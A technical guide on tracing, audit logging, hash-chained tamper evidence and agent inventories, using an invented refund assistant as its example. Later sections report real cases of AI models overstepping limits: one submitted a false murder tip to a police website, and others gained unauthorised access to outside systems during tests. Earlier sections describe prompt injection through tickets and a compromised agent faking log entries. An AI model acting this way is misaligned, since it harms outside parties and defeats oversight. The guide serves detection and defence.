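| Claude Agent SDK | No | The builder's collector | No | Change the exporter's address | Leave `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` unset |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes in Python, no in C# | None until the builder adds an exporter | No | Configure a different exporter | Configure no exporter |
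| Google ADK | Built in, but the builder turns on export | Google Cloud, if the builder selects it | In spans yes, in log events no | Configure a different exporter | Leave export off |
| LangChain/LangGraph | No | LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring service | Yes | Change the LangSmith address or export through OpenTelemetry | Leave `LANGSMITH_TRACING` unset |
| Bare API loop | No | None | None | Add a tracing library | Nothing to disable |

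OpenAI's SDK shares the most by default. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* states that tracing is on in normal server-side use, and that a trace usually includes model calls, tool calls with their outputs, handoffs and guardrails. The SDK code (OpenAI, 2025) shows that the setting to include content in traces is also on by default. A refund assistant with no tracing settings would therefore send OpenAI every ticket, order record and email in its traces.

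If the assistant uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI already receives that text in the model calls. The trace adds another stored copy, which colleagues with access to the dashboard can browse. If the assistant uses another supplier's model, the trace may also send the text to OpenAI, which would not otherwise receive it. OpenAI's *Configuring the SDK* explains that tracing uses the OpenAI key in the program's environment by default, so a key left over from an earlier version could be enough to send the shop's tickets to OpenAI.

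Organisations under OpenAI's zero-data-retention policy cannot use this tracing, according to the SDK's guide, *Tracing*. These organisations tend to handle the most sensitive data, and they have to set up their own logging from the start.

Other builders can keep the trace and drop the content by turning off OpenAI's `trace_include_sensitive_data` setting, either for one run or for the whole program. However, in August 2025 a user called panilya reported, in *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools*, that content from agents used as tools still appeared with the setting off. A builder can check for this by putting a made-up card number in a test ticket and searching the trace for it.

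Turning off tracing does not remove every copy either. In a forum post titled *Sensitive data in logs*, a user had disabled tracing and set two more variables to prevent logging, but still found sensitive data in the logs on OpenAI's dashboard. Those two variables control the messages that the SDK writes on the builder's own machine, not what OpenAI stores when it receives an API request.

The Claude Agent SDK, by contrast, exports no telemetry until the builder turns it on and chooses an exporter. Spans need a further setting because they are still in beta. The data goes straight to the builder's collector, a program that receives and forwards telemetry. According to Openlayer, a monitoring company, tool inputs and outputs are left out unless the builder sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` and `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`. Even without telemetry, the full transcript is still on the local disk.

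Builders can switch this telemetry off by accident. In TypeScript, any environment variables the builder passes to the SDK replace all the inherited ones. If the shop's developers turned telemetry on in the container and later passed one unrelated variable in code, they would lose the telemetry settings without an error message.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether recording is on by default in Agent Framework's Python library. The *Observability* page says it is off, but Microsoft's developers wrote a change in May 2026 to turn it on, and by June the Microsoft README described it as on. Either way, nothing leaves the program until the builder installs an exporter. Recording content requires a separate setting. Microsoft's C# examples turn that setting on and only afterwards warn that it is meant for development and testing, so a developer who copies them will record content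 too.

Microsoft's sample trace contains the agent's instructions but no messages. A shop whose instructions mention refund limits or internal rules should check its traces for these details before sending them to an outside service. Microsoft also warns that the most detailed log level, `Trace`, writes whole conversations to the ordinary log, regardless of the telemetry settings.

In Google's ADK, two settings control whether message content is recorded. Google Cloud's *Instrument ADK applications with OpenTelemetry* describes one that attaches messages as separate events, and skills.sh's *adk-observability-guide* lists its default as metadata only. The other, `ADK_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT_IN_SPANS`, applies to spans, and Google Cloud recommends setting it to false to keep personal data out of them. A builder who knows only about the first setting could believe that content recording is off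 while the spans still contain messages. Projects generated from Google's templates are already set up to export to Google Cloud.

A bare API loop produces only the records that its builder writes. The builder can add a tracing library to the client that calls the model, but it will record only model calls, so the builder has to add separate spans for the loop's tools. The model's supplier may keep records whether or not the builder does. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, and customers need its approval to have their content excluded from them.

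### How spans leave the program, and how they get lost

A processor controls when finished spans go to an exporter, which sends them over the network. Progress' *Processor* (2026) explains that a simple processor passes on each span as soon as it ends, while a batch processor collects finished spans and passes them on together. Batching reduces the number of network requests but keeps spans in memory until they are sent.

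Suppose the refund assistant sends a batch every five seconds and its container runs out of memory just after a refund:

| Time | Event | Location of the refund span |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07 | A batch leaves with the spans up to `find_order` | Not finished yet |
| 14:03:08 | `issue_refund` pays the customer and ends | The program's memory |
| 14:03:10 | The operating system kills the program | Lost |
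| 14:03:12 | The next batch would have left | Lost |

The payment provider has a record of the refund, but the trace stops at `find_order`. A developer relying on the trace might conclude that the assistant crashed before issuing the refund and run the ticket again. Batching therefore loses the most trace data from runs that crash, which are often the ones that need investigating.

A simple processor would probably have saved the refund span, but it adds a network request to every step. It would still have lost the `invoke_agent` span, which was open when the program died, so the saved spans would refer to a missing parent.

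By default, the Claude Agent SDK exports traces and logs every 5 seconds and metrics every 60 seconds, and builders can shorten these intervals. When the program ends normally, the SDK tries to send any remaining data but stops after a short time if the collector responds slowly. OpenAI's Python SDK also exports in the background every few seconds. In the JavaScript version, periodic export is off in browsers and on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs short programs on demand. OpenAI tells builders to force an export there before the program ends.

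The collector can also lose spans. In November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Blog* (2026) announced that the project was deprecating the collector's batch processor. Furst Morgado's *Why the OpenTelemetry Batch Processor is Going Away (Eventually)* explains that the processor has weaknesses when a collector restarts. Current guidance is to batch in the exporter and keep queued data in persistent storage.

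Failed exports can go unnoticed too. If the collector is unreachable, the Claude Agent SDK drops the data and the agent keeps running, with no error in the application unless the builder has turned on diagnostics. This could easily happen in the locked-down container described earlier if the developers forgot to add the collector to the proxy's list of allowed destinations. Their dashboard would be empty, as it would be on a day with no activity. They could detect the missing data by comparing each day's `issue_refund` spans with the payment provider's list of refunds.

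### Adding a destination or replacing one

A builder who wants traces on the organisation's own servers can add a second destination or replace the first. In OpenAI's SDK, `add_trace_processor` sends traces to the new destination as well as to OpenAI. `set_trace_processors` removes the existing processors, so OpenAI receives traces only if the builder adds OpenAI's processor back.

The difference is easy to miss because traces appear in the new dashboard either way. If the shop's privacy officer asked the developers to keep traces in-house and they used `add_trace_processor`, OpenAI would still get a copy of every ticket. Setting `OPENAI_AGENTS_DISABLE_TRACING` would stop those copies, but it would also cut off the shop's own processor.

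Monitoring companies' add-ons make this choice for the builder. The JavaScript add-on from Arize replaces OpenAI's exporter by default but has an option to keep both. Add-ons can also record content by default, even though the OpenTelemetry conventions make it optional. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* (2026) records prompts and replies unless the builder sets `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT` to false.

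### Privacy or evidence?

Suppose the assistant pays six refunds because of the broken-kettle ticket, which claims a manager's approval. A trace without content shows one `read_ticket` span followed by six `issue_refund` spans. That pattern is suspicious, but an investigator can't tell from it whether the ticket contained an injected instruction, the model misread an honest complaint, or the customer really received six faulty products. If the trace includes content, the investigator can read the ticket and see which orders the model chose.

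A full trace shows what the model read and what it then requested. People have to infer why it made that request because, as Wang points out, these spans do not expose a model's private reasoning.

The privacy risk grows with every turn, because the program sends the conversation to the model again and the trace records another copy. In the kettle trace, the ticket's text would appear five times, once in the result of `read_ticket` and once in the input to each of the four later model calls. Microsoft warns that tracing both the agent and its model client duplicates the messages again. If the customer asked the shop to delete their data, the shop would have to find every copy.

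Recorded content can also include secrets. If an agent reads a settings file that contains a password, the password ends up in the trace, and many more people often have access to the monitoring dashboard than to the file.

Microsoft advises against ever recording content in production. Anthropic tells builders to leave content recording off unless their organisation has approved its monitoring system for the data the agent handles. Anthropic's rule suits the refund assistant better. The assistant pays out money based on text that strangers write, so without a record of that text the shop often could not explain a wrong payment. The shop would lose little by following Microsoft's rule for an agent that only sorts tickets into categories.

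### Redaction and separate storage

Some monitoring services remove sensitive data after they receive it, but they may not catch all of it. In November 2025, *Data Privacy*, a documentation page from the error-tracking service Sentry, listed seven agent fields that Sentry's default scrubbing did not cover, including prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs. Sentry has since extended the scrubbing to agent fields. The current page lists five kinds of value that Sentry replaces in those fields: email addresses, credit card numbers, IBANs (international bank account numbers), US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens (a kind of access key).

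That list does not include customers' names, home addresses, phone numbers or ordinary passwords. Sentry deliberately uses narrower rules for these fields to keep conversations readable. Since version 3.0, its Python SDK has also collected prompts and replies by default, whereas earlier versions collected them only if the builder enabled it. A shop that installed the update without reading the release notes could start sending tickets to Sentry.

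Redaction at source avoids depending on the recipient, because the program removes sensitive data before the exporter sends anything. For tool arguments, it is safer to list what may leave than to search for what may not. In this invented function, any argument that the developers add later stays out of the trace until somebody lists it:

```
def traced_arguments(args):
    return {
        "order_id": args["order_id"],
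        "cents": args["cents"],
        "recipient": keyed_hash(args["recipient"]),
    }
```

The keyed hash replaces each payment card number with a code that is always the same for that card, so an investigator can see that six refunds went to one card without learning its number. Anyone who can search the order database can still use the order number to identify the customer, so the trace remains personal data and needs access controls.

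This method does not work for the ticket itself, because free text has no fixed fields, and a filter that removed every name and address might also remove the sentence about the manager. The shop can instead put the text in a separate store and include only a reference to it in the span. Developers could then use the traces every day, while only the people who investigate incidents could open the tickets. The store could also delete each ticket after a set period.

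Some SDKs already support part of this. Google's `EVENT_ONLY` setting records messages as events, which an operator can send elsewhere. To keep the same text out of ADK's own spans, the builder also has to set `ADK_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT_IN_SPANS` to false. In 2025 OpenTelemetry added a hook to its Python tools that uploads message content to storage the builder chooses. The builder still has to restrict access to that storage and make sure the upload finishes before the program ends, or the span will contain a reference to content that was never saved.

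## Which events must the builder log so that an incident can be reconstructed?

Developers can tolerate gaps in a trace because they can usually run the agent again, but an investigator can't repeat a refund that went to a stranger's account last month. For such cases the shop needs an audit log that records every important action and on whose authority the agent acted, and that makes any later change to its entries detectable.

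### Where a trace falls short

Many teams save money by keeping only a random sample of their traces. If the shop keeps 10% of runs, the chance of keeping at least one of n harmful runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one bad refund and 47% for six in separate runs. Some monitoring tools wait until a run ends and keep its trace if it had an error or a long delay. Such a tool would usually discard the trace of a refund to the wrong account, because the run finishes at normal speed and without an error.

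Traces can also change or disappear. A redaction filter may remove the sentence that explains an incident, a developer with dashboard access may be able to delete a run, and monitoring services often delete traces after a few weeks.

Even a complete trace may not show under whose authority the agent acted. The kettle trace in the previous section records that `issue_refund` ran for 0.9 seconds, but not whether a rule or an employee allowed the payment, or which customer the assistant was acting for.

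The shop can keep sampling its traces if it writes the audit log separately and for every run. The log can be much smaller than the traces because it doesn't need the timing of every step or a new copy of the conversation for each model call.

### The events and their fields

| Event | Fields | Best place to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a run | User and how the program verified them; agent's name; versions of the code, prompt and model | The program that starts the run |
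| Retrieval | Source, record number, and version or hash of the content | Tool wrapper |
| Tool call requested | Tool's full name, arguments, call ID and agent | Hook |
| Decision | Allowed or refused; the rule and its version, or the person and what they were shown | Approval function, or the service that enforces the rule |
| Credential used | Account or token ID, its permissions, and the user it represents | Credential proxy or gateway |
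| Result in the outside system | The provider's own reference, amount, recipient and status | Receiving system, with a copy from the tool wrapper |
| Memory write | Old and new content, and the run and source behind the change | Wrapper around the memory store |
| Handoff | Sending agent, receiving agent and what the first passed to the second | Hook or the code that connects the agents |
| Configuration change | Setting, old and new value, who made the change and who approved it | Deployment system |

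The requested model name may be an alias that the supplier later points to a newer version, so the log should also contain the model name from the response. An investigator can use a hash to confirm which version of the prompt the agent used, but still needs the text, so the shop has to keep old prompts. The log should contain the credential's ID but not the key itself.

The log should include memory writes because they can affect runs weeks later. If an agent stores a note that a customer prefers refunds to a certain account, the log should identify the ticket the note came from. An investigator who finds one false note can then search for others from the same source.

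An action with consequences needs one entry before it happens and another afterwards. This invented wrapper around `issue_refund` writes both:

```
def refund_tool(call, context):
    ids = {"case": context.case_id, "call": call.id}
    audit.write("requested", ids, call.arguments,
                customer=context.customer,
                decision=context.decisions[call.id])   # no log entry, no refund
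    try:
        result = issue_refund(**call.arguments, context=context)
    except Exception as error:
        audit.write("outcome unknown", ids, type(error).__name__)
        raise
    audit.write("result", ids, result)
    return result
```

If the container crashes during the payment, the log contains a request without a result, so the developers know to check with the payment provider before they run the ticket again. An exception also leaves the outcome unknown, because the provider may have paid just before the connection failed. The last entry also records the text of any refusal, so an investigator can distinguish the refusal from a refund.

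The first `audit.write` must finish before the payment starts, so if the log fails, refunds stop too. That is a reasonable tradeoff for payments. For `find_order`, the shop might prefer to continue when the log fails and send the entry later.

### What each capture point misses

A hook is a convenient place to record what the model requested. In the Claude Agent SDK, every hook receives the session ID, and tool hooks inside a subagent also receive the subagent's ID. A tool use ID links the hooks that run before and after a call. Anthropic suggests leaving out the matcher to log every tool call, which also covers tools added later.

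Anthropic's guide also describes behaviour that can leave gaps or errors in a log built on hooks:

- Hooks may not run when the agent reaches its turn limit, because the session ends first.
- Hooks for the same event run in parallel, and one of them can rewrite the tool's arguments. A logging hook may therefore record the model's original request instead of what the tool received.
- If a `PostToolUse` hook times out, the run continues. The action has taken place, but its log entry may be missing.
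- The TypeScript SDK has hooks for configuration changes, model switches and refusals in auto mode. The Python SDK has none of the three, so Python builders have to record these events in another way.

One of the guide's examples sends a message to a web address after each tool call. The message contains only the tool's name and the time, and if it fails to send, the program prints an error and continues. This is enough for a notification, but a builder who used it as an audit log would know that a refund took place at 14:03 but not who received it.

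| Capture point | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | The model's request, the session and the agent | The effect in the outside system, and any script that bypasses the tool |
| Tool wrapper | The arguments the tool received and the reply from the service | Calls that the SDK refused earlier, and tools that a supplier hosts |
| Gateway or credential proxy | The destination and credential of all traffic that passes through it | Functions inside the agent's program, and the reason for a call |
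| Receiving system | What happened to the money or the data | The prompt, the model and the approver, unless the agent sends a reference to them |

No single logging point captures every event, so the shop should combine a hook or wrapper with the payment provider's records. A refund in the provider's records without a matching request in the audit log would suggest that something had bypassed the tool.

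### One identifier across agents and services

To combine entries from four places, the shop needs a common identifier. The program can create a case ID when a ticket arrives and carry it through the whole case:

1. The program stores the case ID in the agent's context, where tools can read it but the model can't change it.
2. In a handoff, the connecting code gives the same ID to the second agent.
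3. In a call to an MCP server, the client puts the ID in the request's `_meta` field, which the protocol reserves for additional information. The server has to copy it into its own log and into any further calls.
4. In a call to a web service, the program puts the ID in a header.
5. In a refund, the tool writes the ID into the payment's reference field, if the provider offers one.

Tracing libraries already pass on a similar identifier. The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard defines a header for it:

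```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c07e92d45b6f13-3fa81c6e5b90d274-01
```

The four parts are the format version, the trace ID, the ID of the calling span, and a flag that shows whether the caller may have recorded the trace. The audit log should include the trace ID so that developers can move from an entry to the full trace. It should include every run, whatever the flag's value, because otherwise it would omit the runs that sampling drops.

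The trace ID can't replace the case ID, since one case may involve several traces. If an employee approves a refund the next morning, the program may start a new trace when it resumes.

The program should always supply the case ID. If the model filled it in as an argument, an injected instruction could make the model file a refund under another customer's case. The shop's first service should also create a new ID for each ticket instead of accepting one from the customer's browser.

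### The refund assistant pays the wrong account

Suppose the shop has put a general support agent in front of the refund assistant. The support agent has a tool called `change_refund_account`, meant for customers whose card has expired. On Wednesday a customer returns a 40-euro kettle, and the refund assistant issues the refund. On Friday the customer writes that no money has arrived.

The check in `issue_refund` worked as written. It compares the recipient with the payment method on the order, but the order contained the wrong account. The next table compares what an investigator can learn from Wednesday's trace, which has no message content, with what they can learn from the audit log.

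| Question | Wednesday's trace | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant call `issue_refund`? | Yes, at 14:03 | Yes, at 14:03 |
| Did the provider pay, and whom? | No answer | It paid 40 euros to an account ending in 4417 (result) |
| Where did the model get the account? | No answer | From the order record (retrieval) |
| Who allowed the payment? | No answer | The rule for refunds of up to 100 euros, without an employee (decision) |
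| Who put the account on the order? | No answer | The support agent, on Monday, in a ticket from a different customer (tool call) |
| Since when has this been possible? | No answer | Since release 31, which added the tool (configuration change) |
| Who else may have lost money? | No answer | Every customer whose refund account the tool has changed (tool calls) |

The code of release 31 then shows that the new tool accepts any order number without checking that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket. Fixing this flaw takes one line in that tool, and the refund assistant needs no change.

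If the shop had recorded message content, Wednesday's trace would also show the account number and that the model copied it from the order. The investigator would still not find Monday's run from that trace, because Monday's run belongs to another customer's case and has a different case ID. Only the order number connects the two runs, so each log entry should also list the records that the action read or changed.

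### Making changes to the log visible

Whoever arranged Monday's change might want to delete the entry that records it. A hash chain makes such a deletion visible. A hash function H, such as SHA-256, turns any text into a short value, and nobody can in practice find a second text with the same value. The log stores a hash with every entry:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous entry, and || means joining the two. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0.

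| Entry | Text | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| e_1 | Support agent changes the refund account on an order | h_1 = H(h_0 \|\| e_1) |
| e_2 | Refund assistant requests a refund on that order | h_2 = H(h_1 \|\| e_2) |
| e_3 | Provider pays 40 euros | h_3 = H(h_2 \|\| e_3) |

If an intruder rewrites e_1, its hash no longer matches h_1. If the intruder replaces h_1 as well, h_2 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle has the same effect.

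However, the hash function is public, so an intruder who can write to the whole log can change an entry and quickly recalculate every later hash. The new chain is consistent, and only an earlier copy of h_3 reveals the change. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the shorter chain is still valid. The latest hash must therefore be stored where the agent's account cannot write. A separate logging service could receive the entries, calculate the chain and regularly save the latest hash and the number of entries under its own account. If it saves them once an hour, an intruder who also takes over the log can rewrite at most the last hour of entries unnoticed.

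The chain protects entries only after the service has received them. A compromised agent can send a false entry or none at all, which is another reason to compare the log with the payment provider's records.

Hash chains also conflict with requests to delete personal data, because removing a customer's entry breaks the chain. If the shop keeps ticket text in the separate store described earlier, the log needs only a hash of it. The program should add a random value to the text before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could check guesses at a short text, such as a name, against the hash. The shop can later delete both the text and the random value without breaking the chain.

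### How well can models find the cause of a failure?

A long incident can produce hundreds of log entries, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the one that records the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) compared three methods on logs of failed tasks from multi-agent systems. In the first, the model receives the complete log at once. In the second, it reads one step at a time and decides after each whether a mistake has occurred. In the third, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until a single step remains.

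The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of the failures but the decisive step in only 14.2%. The study dates from May 2025, and models have improved greatly since, so current ones may well do better.

The figure for agents is less useful than the figure for steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, because one agent may act many times. With a single refund assistant, every answer would name the right agent, but the shop's developers would still need to know which step caused the failure.

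Researchers also define that step in different ways. The *Mechanistic Study* uses the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the kettle case, the step is Monday's change of account under the first definition. Under the second, it is Wednesday's payment, because an employee could still have corrected the account until then. Developers can use the first definition to find what to repair and the second to find the last moment at which a check could have helped. Accuracy figures based on different definitions are therefore not comparable.

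These experiments are also easier than the shop's case, because the model is told that the task failed and the transcript contains the mistake. Wednesday's transcript does not contain Monday's ticket, so no model could find the cause in it. Tests are moving towards harder cases, and *RecordRoute* (2026), a paper on auditing agent failures, cites LongRCA Bench, which covers long runs. For now, a model can suggest where to look, but a person should check its answer against the log entries before changing code or blaming a customer.

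### Who reads the log?

An incident can sit in a log for months before anyone notices it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and falsely stated that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

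According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They then found the tip in the website's own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

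The police had therefore held a record since July, but they didn't know an AI model had written it. Only Anthropic could make that connection, which it did by reviewing its own material. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it might never have found the case.

A search for broken instructions might also have missed the tip. ABC News reports that Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid sending an ordinary form. A reviewer has to look for effects on the outside world as well as breaches of the rules.

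Another Anthropic investigation initially missed an incident because its search was too narrow. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August and found a fourth case in it, from January.

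Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

Anthropic has also added a classifier that works while the agent runs, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

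The shop can use the same two stages on a small scale. A daily program could flag every refund to an account changed in the previous week, and every refund without a matching request in the audit log. An employee would then read the flagged cases. The first rule would have flagged the kettle refund on Wednesday, two days before the customer complained. Because the shop can only write rules for problems it has thought of, the employee should also read a few randomly chosen runs each week. The search should include every agent's log, even if an agent seems unable to move money, because the support agent seemed unable to as well.

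### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. These include AI used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. The refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants normally would.

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

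Two other articles set how long organisations must keep the logs. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. The compliance guide *record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers.

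An organisation that builds its own agent can have the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Under the Act, a provider can be anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, and a deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. If the shop wrote the recruitment agent itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three articles. For some products, the European Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 12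 and 19 where existing product law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify which.

Builders should treat Article 12 as a minimum. For an agent that ranks job applicants, it does not list the approver, credential or prompt version as required fields, or mention tamper evidence. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, when a six-month log would no longer have included it.

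## How can agents be found in source code?

The shop's daily checks cover only agents that write to the audit log, so they would miss an agent that a colleague in marketing built last month without any logging. The shop can start by searching its repositories, which probably contain the agent's code.

### Simple searches

Four text searches will find many agents:

| Search | Example | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
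|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | `from agents import Agent` | Bare API loops, and any framework not on the searcher's list | Tutorials, abandoned experiments and unrelated code with the same name |
| Dependency files | `openai-agents` in a lock file | Bare API loops, copied library code and scripts without a dependency file | Packages that the program no longer uses |
| Model API calls | `api.anthropic.com` or `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` | Calls that an SDK makes internally, and calls through a gateway with its own address and keys | Programs that only summarise or translate text |
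| MCP configuration | `mcpServers` in a settings file | Agents whose tools are ordinary functions, and servers that the builder sets up in code | Settings for developers' own coding assistants |

A search for the model API's address would miss the refund assistant, because the SDK makes the API calls in its own code. A search for imports would find it, but OpenAI's Agents SDK for Python is imported as `agents`, so the search would also return an insurer's program that has an `agents` folder for its sales agents. Requiring a second name from the SDK, such as `Runner`, removes most of these false matches.

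*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected Python agent projects from GitHub by searching for imports of five frameworks. Removing forks (copies of other projects), archived projects, and projects in which its software recognised no agent code left 5,399 projects.

An organisation searching its own code should include archived projects, because a program can still be running long after its developers stop changing it. It should also search every branch that a team deploys, whereas the researchers analysed only the latest version of each project's default branch.

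An MCP configuration file names each server and gives its address or the command that starts it, but these details reveal little about what the server can do. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that MCP servers declare what kinds of input and output their tools have, but not what access they need. A server that provides file search may also be able to run shell commands.

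### What does a bill of materials show?

Many organisations already generate a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the packages in a program and their versions. If the shop had one for each program, it could quickly check whether any program contained a malicious LiteLLM release.

The list does not show what an agent can do. Suppose the shop ran a second assistant that used the same packages but could only read tickets and suggest refunds, not pay them. Both assistants would have the same software bill of materials. Removing the approval gate from `issue_refund` would not change it either.

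An AI bill of materials adds models and data to a software bill of materials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the idea to 2023, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued that software bills should include AI models and their dependencies. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on May 12 on what an AI bill should contain. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* lists seven groups of information: the document itself, the system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

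None of the seven groups is specifically about tools or approvals. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the working group considered a separate entry for a system's level of autonomy but decided against it because jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently, for instance through safety requirements.

An agent bill of materials lists an agent's tools, prompts, memory and controls, and shows how they connect. *Inspect with AgBOM*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, proposes a version that covers packages, models, tools, memory, knowledge sources and MCP servers. The bill must change whenever one of these is added, removed or changed, so the builder cannot just write it once at release. The proposal has no separate entry for approval gates.

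| Question about the refund assistant | Software bill | AI bill | Agent bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it include a malicious package? | Yes | Only together with a software bill | Yes, if it lists packages |
| Which model does it use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it pay refunds? | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Must an employee approve a refund? | No | Not necessarily | Only if it lists controls |
| Does the 200-euro ceiling work? | No | No | No |

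*In this table, "yes" means that the bill answers the question.*

Only a test or a reading of the code inside `issue_refund` can answer the last question.

### Do the standard formats have fields for agents?

No final release of CycloneDX or SPDX, the two main formats for these bills, has dedicated fields for agents yet. In mid-November 2026, the current CycloneDX reference was still for version 1.7. It defines 13 component types, including machine-learning models and data, but none for agents or tools, so the shop would have to record the refund assistant as an ordinary application.

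CycloneDX has announced version 2.0 for fall 2026 and expects the standards body Ecma International to approve it in December. The new version will record which tools an agent may call and where it needs human approval. A separate part will record what the agent has done. Comparing the two would show, for example, whether the refund assistant had sent emails without a required approval.

SPDX is further behind. Its existing AI fields describe a model's design, training data and performance. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only, and its news list showed no final version by mid-October. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists security use cases for agents on the roadmap to the second candidate.

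Builders can use free-form properties in the meantime. OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, a draft, stores an agent's model and memory this way and lists the tools on which the agent depends. For the refund assistant, that list would be:

```
"dependencies": [{
  "ref": "refund-assistant",
  "dependsOn": ["read_ticket", "find_order", "issue_refund", "send_email"]
}]
```

The draft also gives components the types `service` and `tool`, which are not among the 13 types in version 1.7, so a strict format checker would reject it. Even a valid file has limited use if every team invents its own property names, because a program comparing bills from several teams would not recognise all the names.

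*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) offers another template for agent bills of materials, with a program that checks whether a bill follows it. Until version 2.0 is available, an organisation should use one set of names for all its agents.

### How AgentFlow reads a tool list

Somebody also has to fill in the bill. Wang and colleagues' program, AgentFlow, does this by static analysis, which means that it examines the code without running it. It looks for six kinds of component:

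| Component | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent | `refund-assistant` |
| Prompt | The builder's instructions |
| Model | `model-x` |
| Capability (tool, MCP server or packaged skill) | `read_ticket`, `find_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_email` |
| Memory state | The stored session |
| Control policy | The approval gate on `issue_refund` |

Finding the components is easier than finding the connections between them. Suppose the developers wrote the refund assistant with OpenAI's SDK:

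```
@function_tool(needs_approval=True)
def issue_refund(order_id: str, cents: int): ...

shop_tools = [read_ticket, find_order, issue_refund, send_email]

assistant = Agent(name="refund-assistant", model="model-x",
                  instructions=REFUND_RULES, tools=shop_tools)

result = await Runner.run(assistant, task, session=session)
```

No line here calls `issue_refund`. The SDK calls it when the model asks for it, so an ordinary analysis of which function calls which would find no link between the assistant and the refund tool. AgentFlow finds the link in four steps:

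1. It recognises the framework's own constructs. `@function_tool` turns a function into a tool, and `Agent(...)` creates an agent with a model, a prompt and tools.
2. It follows each name back to its definition. The argument `tools=shop_tools` leads to the list, and each entry in the list leads to a function.
3. It writes the result as simple facts in a form that is the same for every framework. `BindTool` records that the assistant has the tool, `Call` that it may use it, and `ToolCallArg` and `ToolCallRet` that data passes to the tool and back.
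4. It turns the facts into connections in three graphs.

The component graph shows which parts belong together. The control-flow graph shows what each agent can start, and the data-flow graph shows where information can travel. For the refund assistant, and assuming that AgentFlow recognises the approval setting, they would look like this:

```
COMPONENTS
refund-assistant ─── instructions
                 ├── model-x
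                 ├── session
                 ├── read_ticket
                 ├── find_order
                 ├── issue_refund ─── approval gate
                 └── send_email

CONTROL FLOW
refund-assistant ──> read_ticket
refund-assistant ──> find_order
refund-assistant ──> approval gate ──> issue_refund
refund-assistant ──> send_email

DATA FLOW
instructions     ──> refund-assistant
refund-assistant <─> session          (writes and reads)
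refund-assistant <─> each of the tools  (arguments and results)
```

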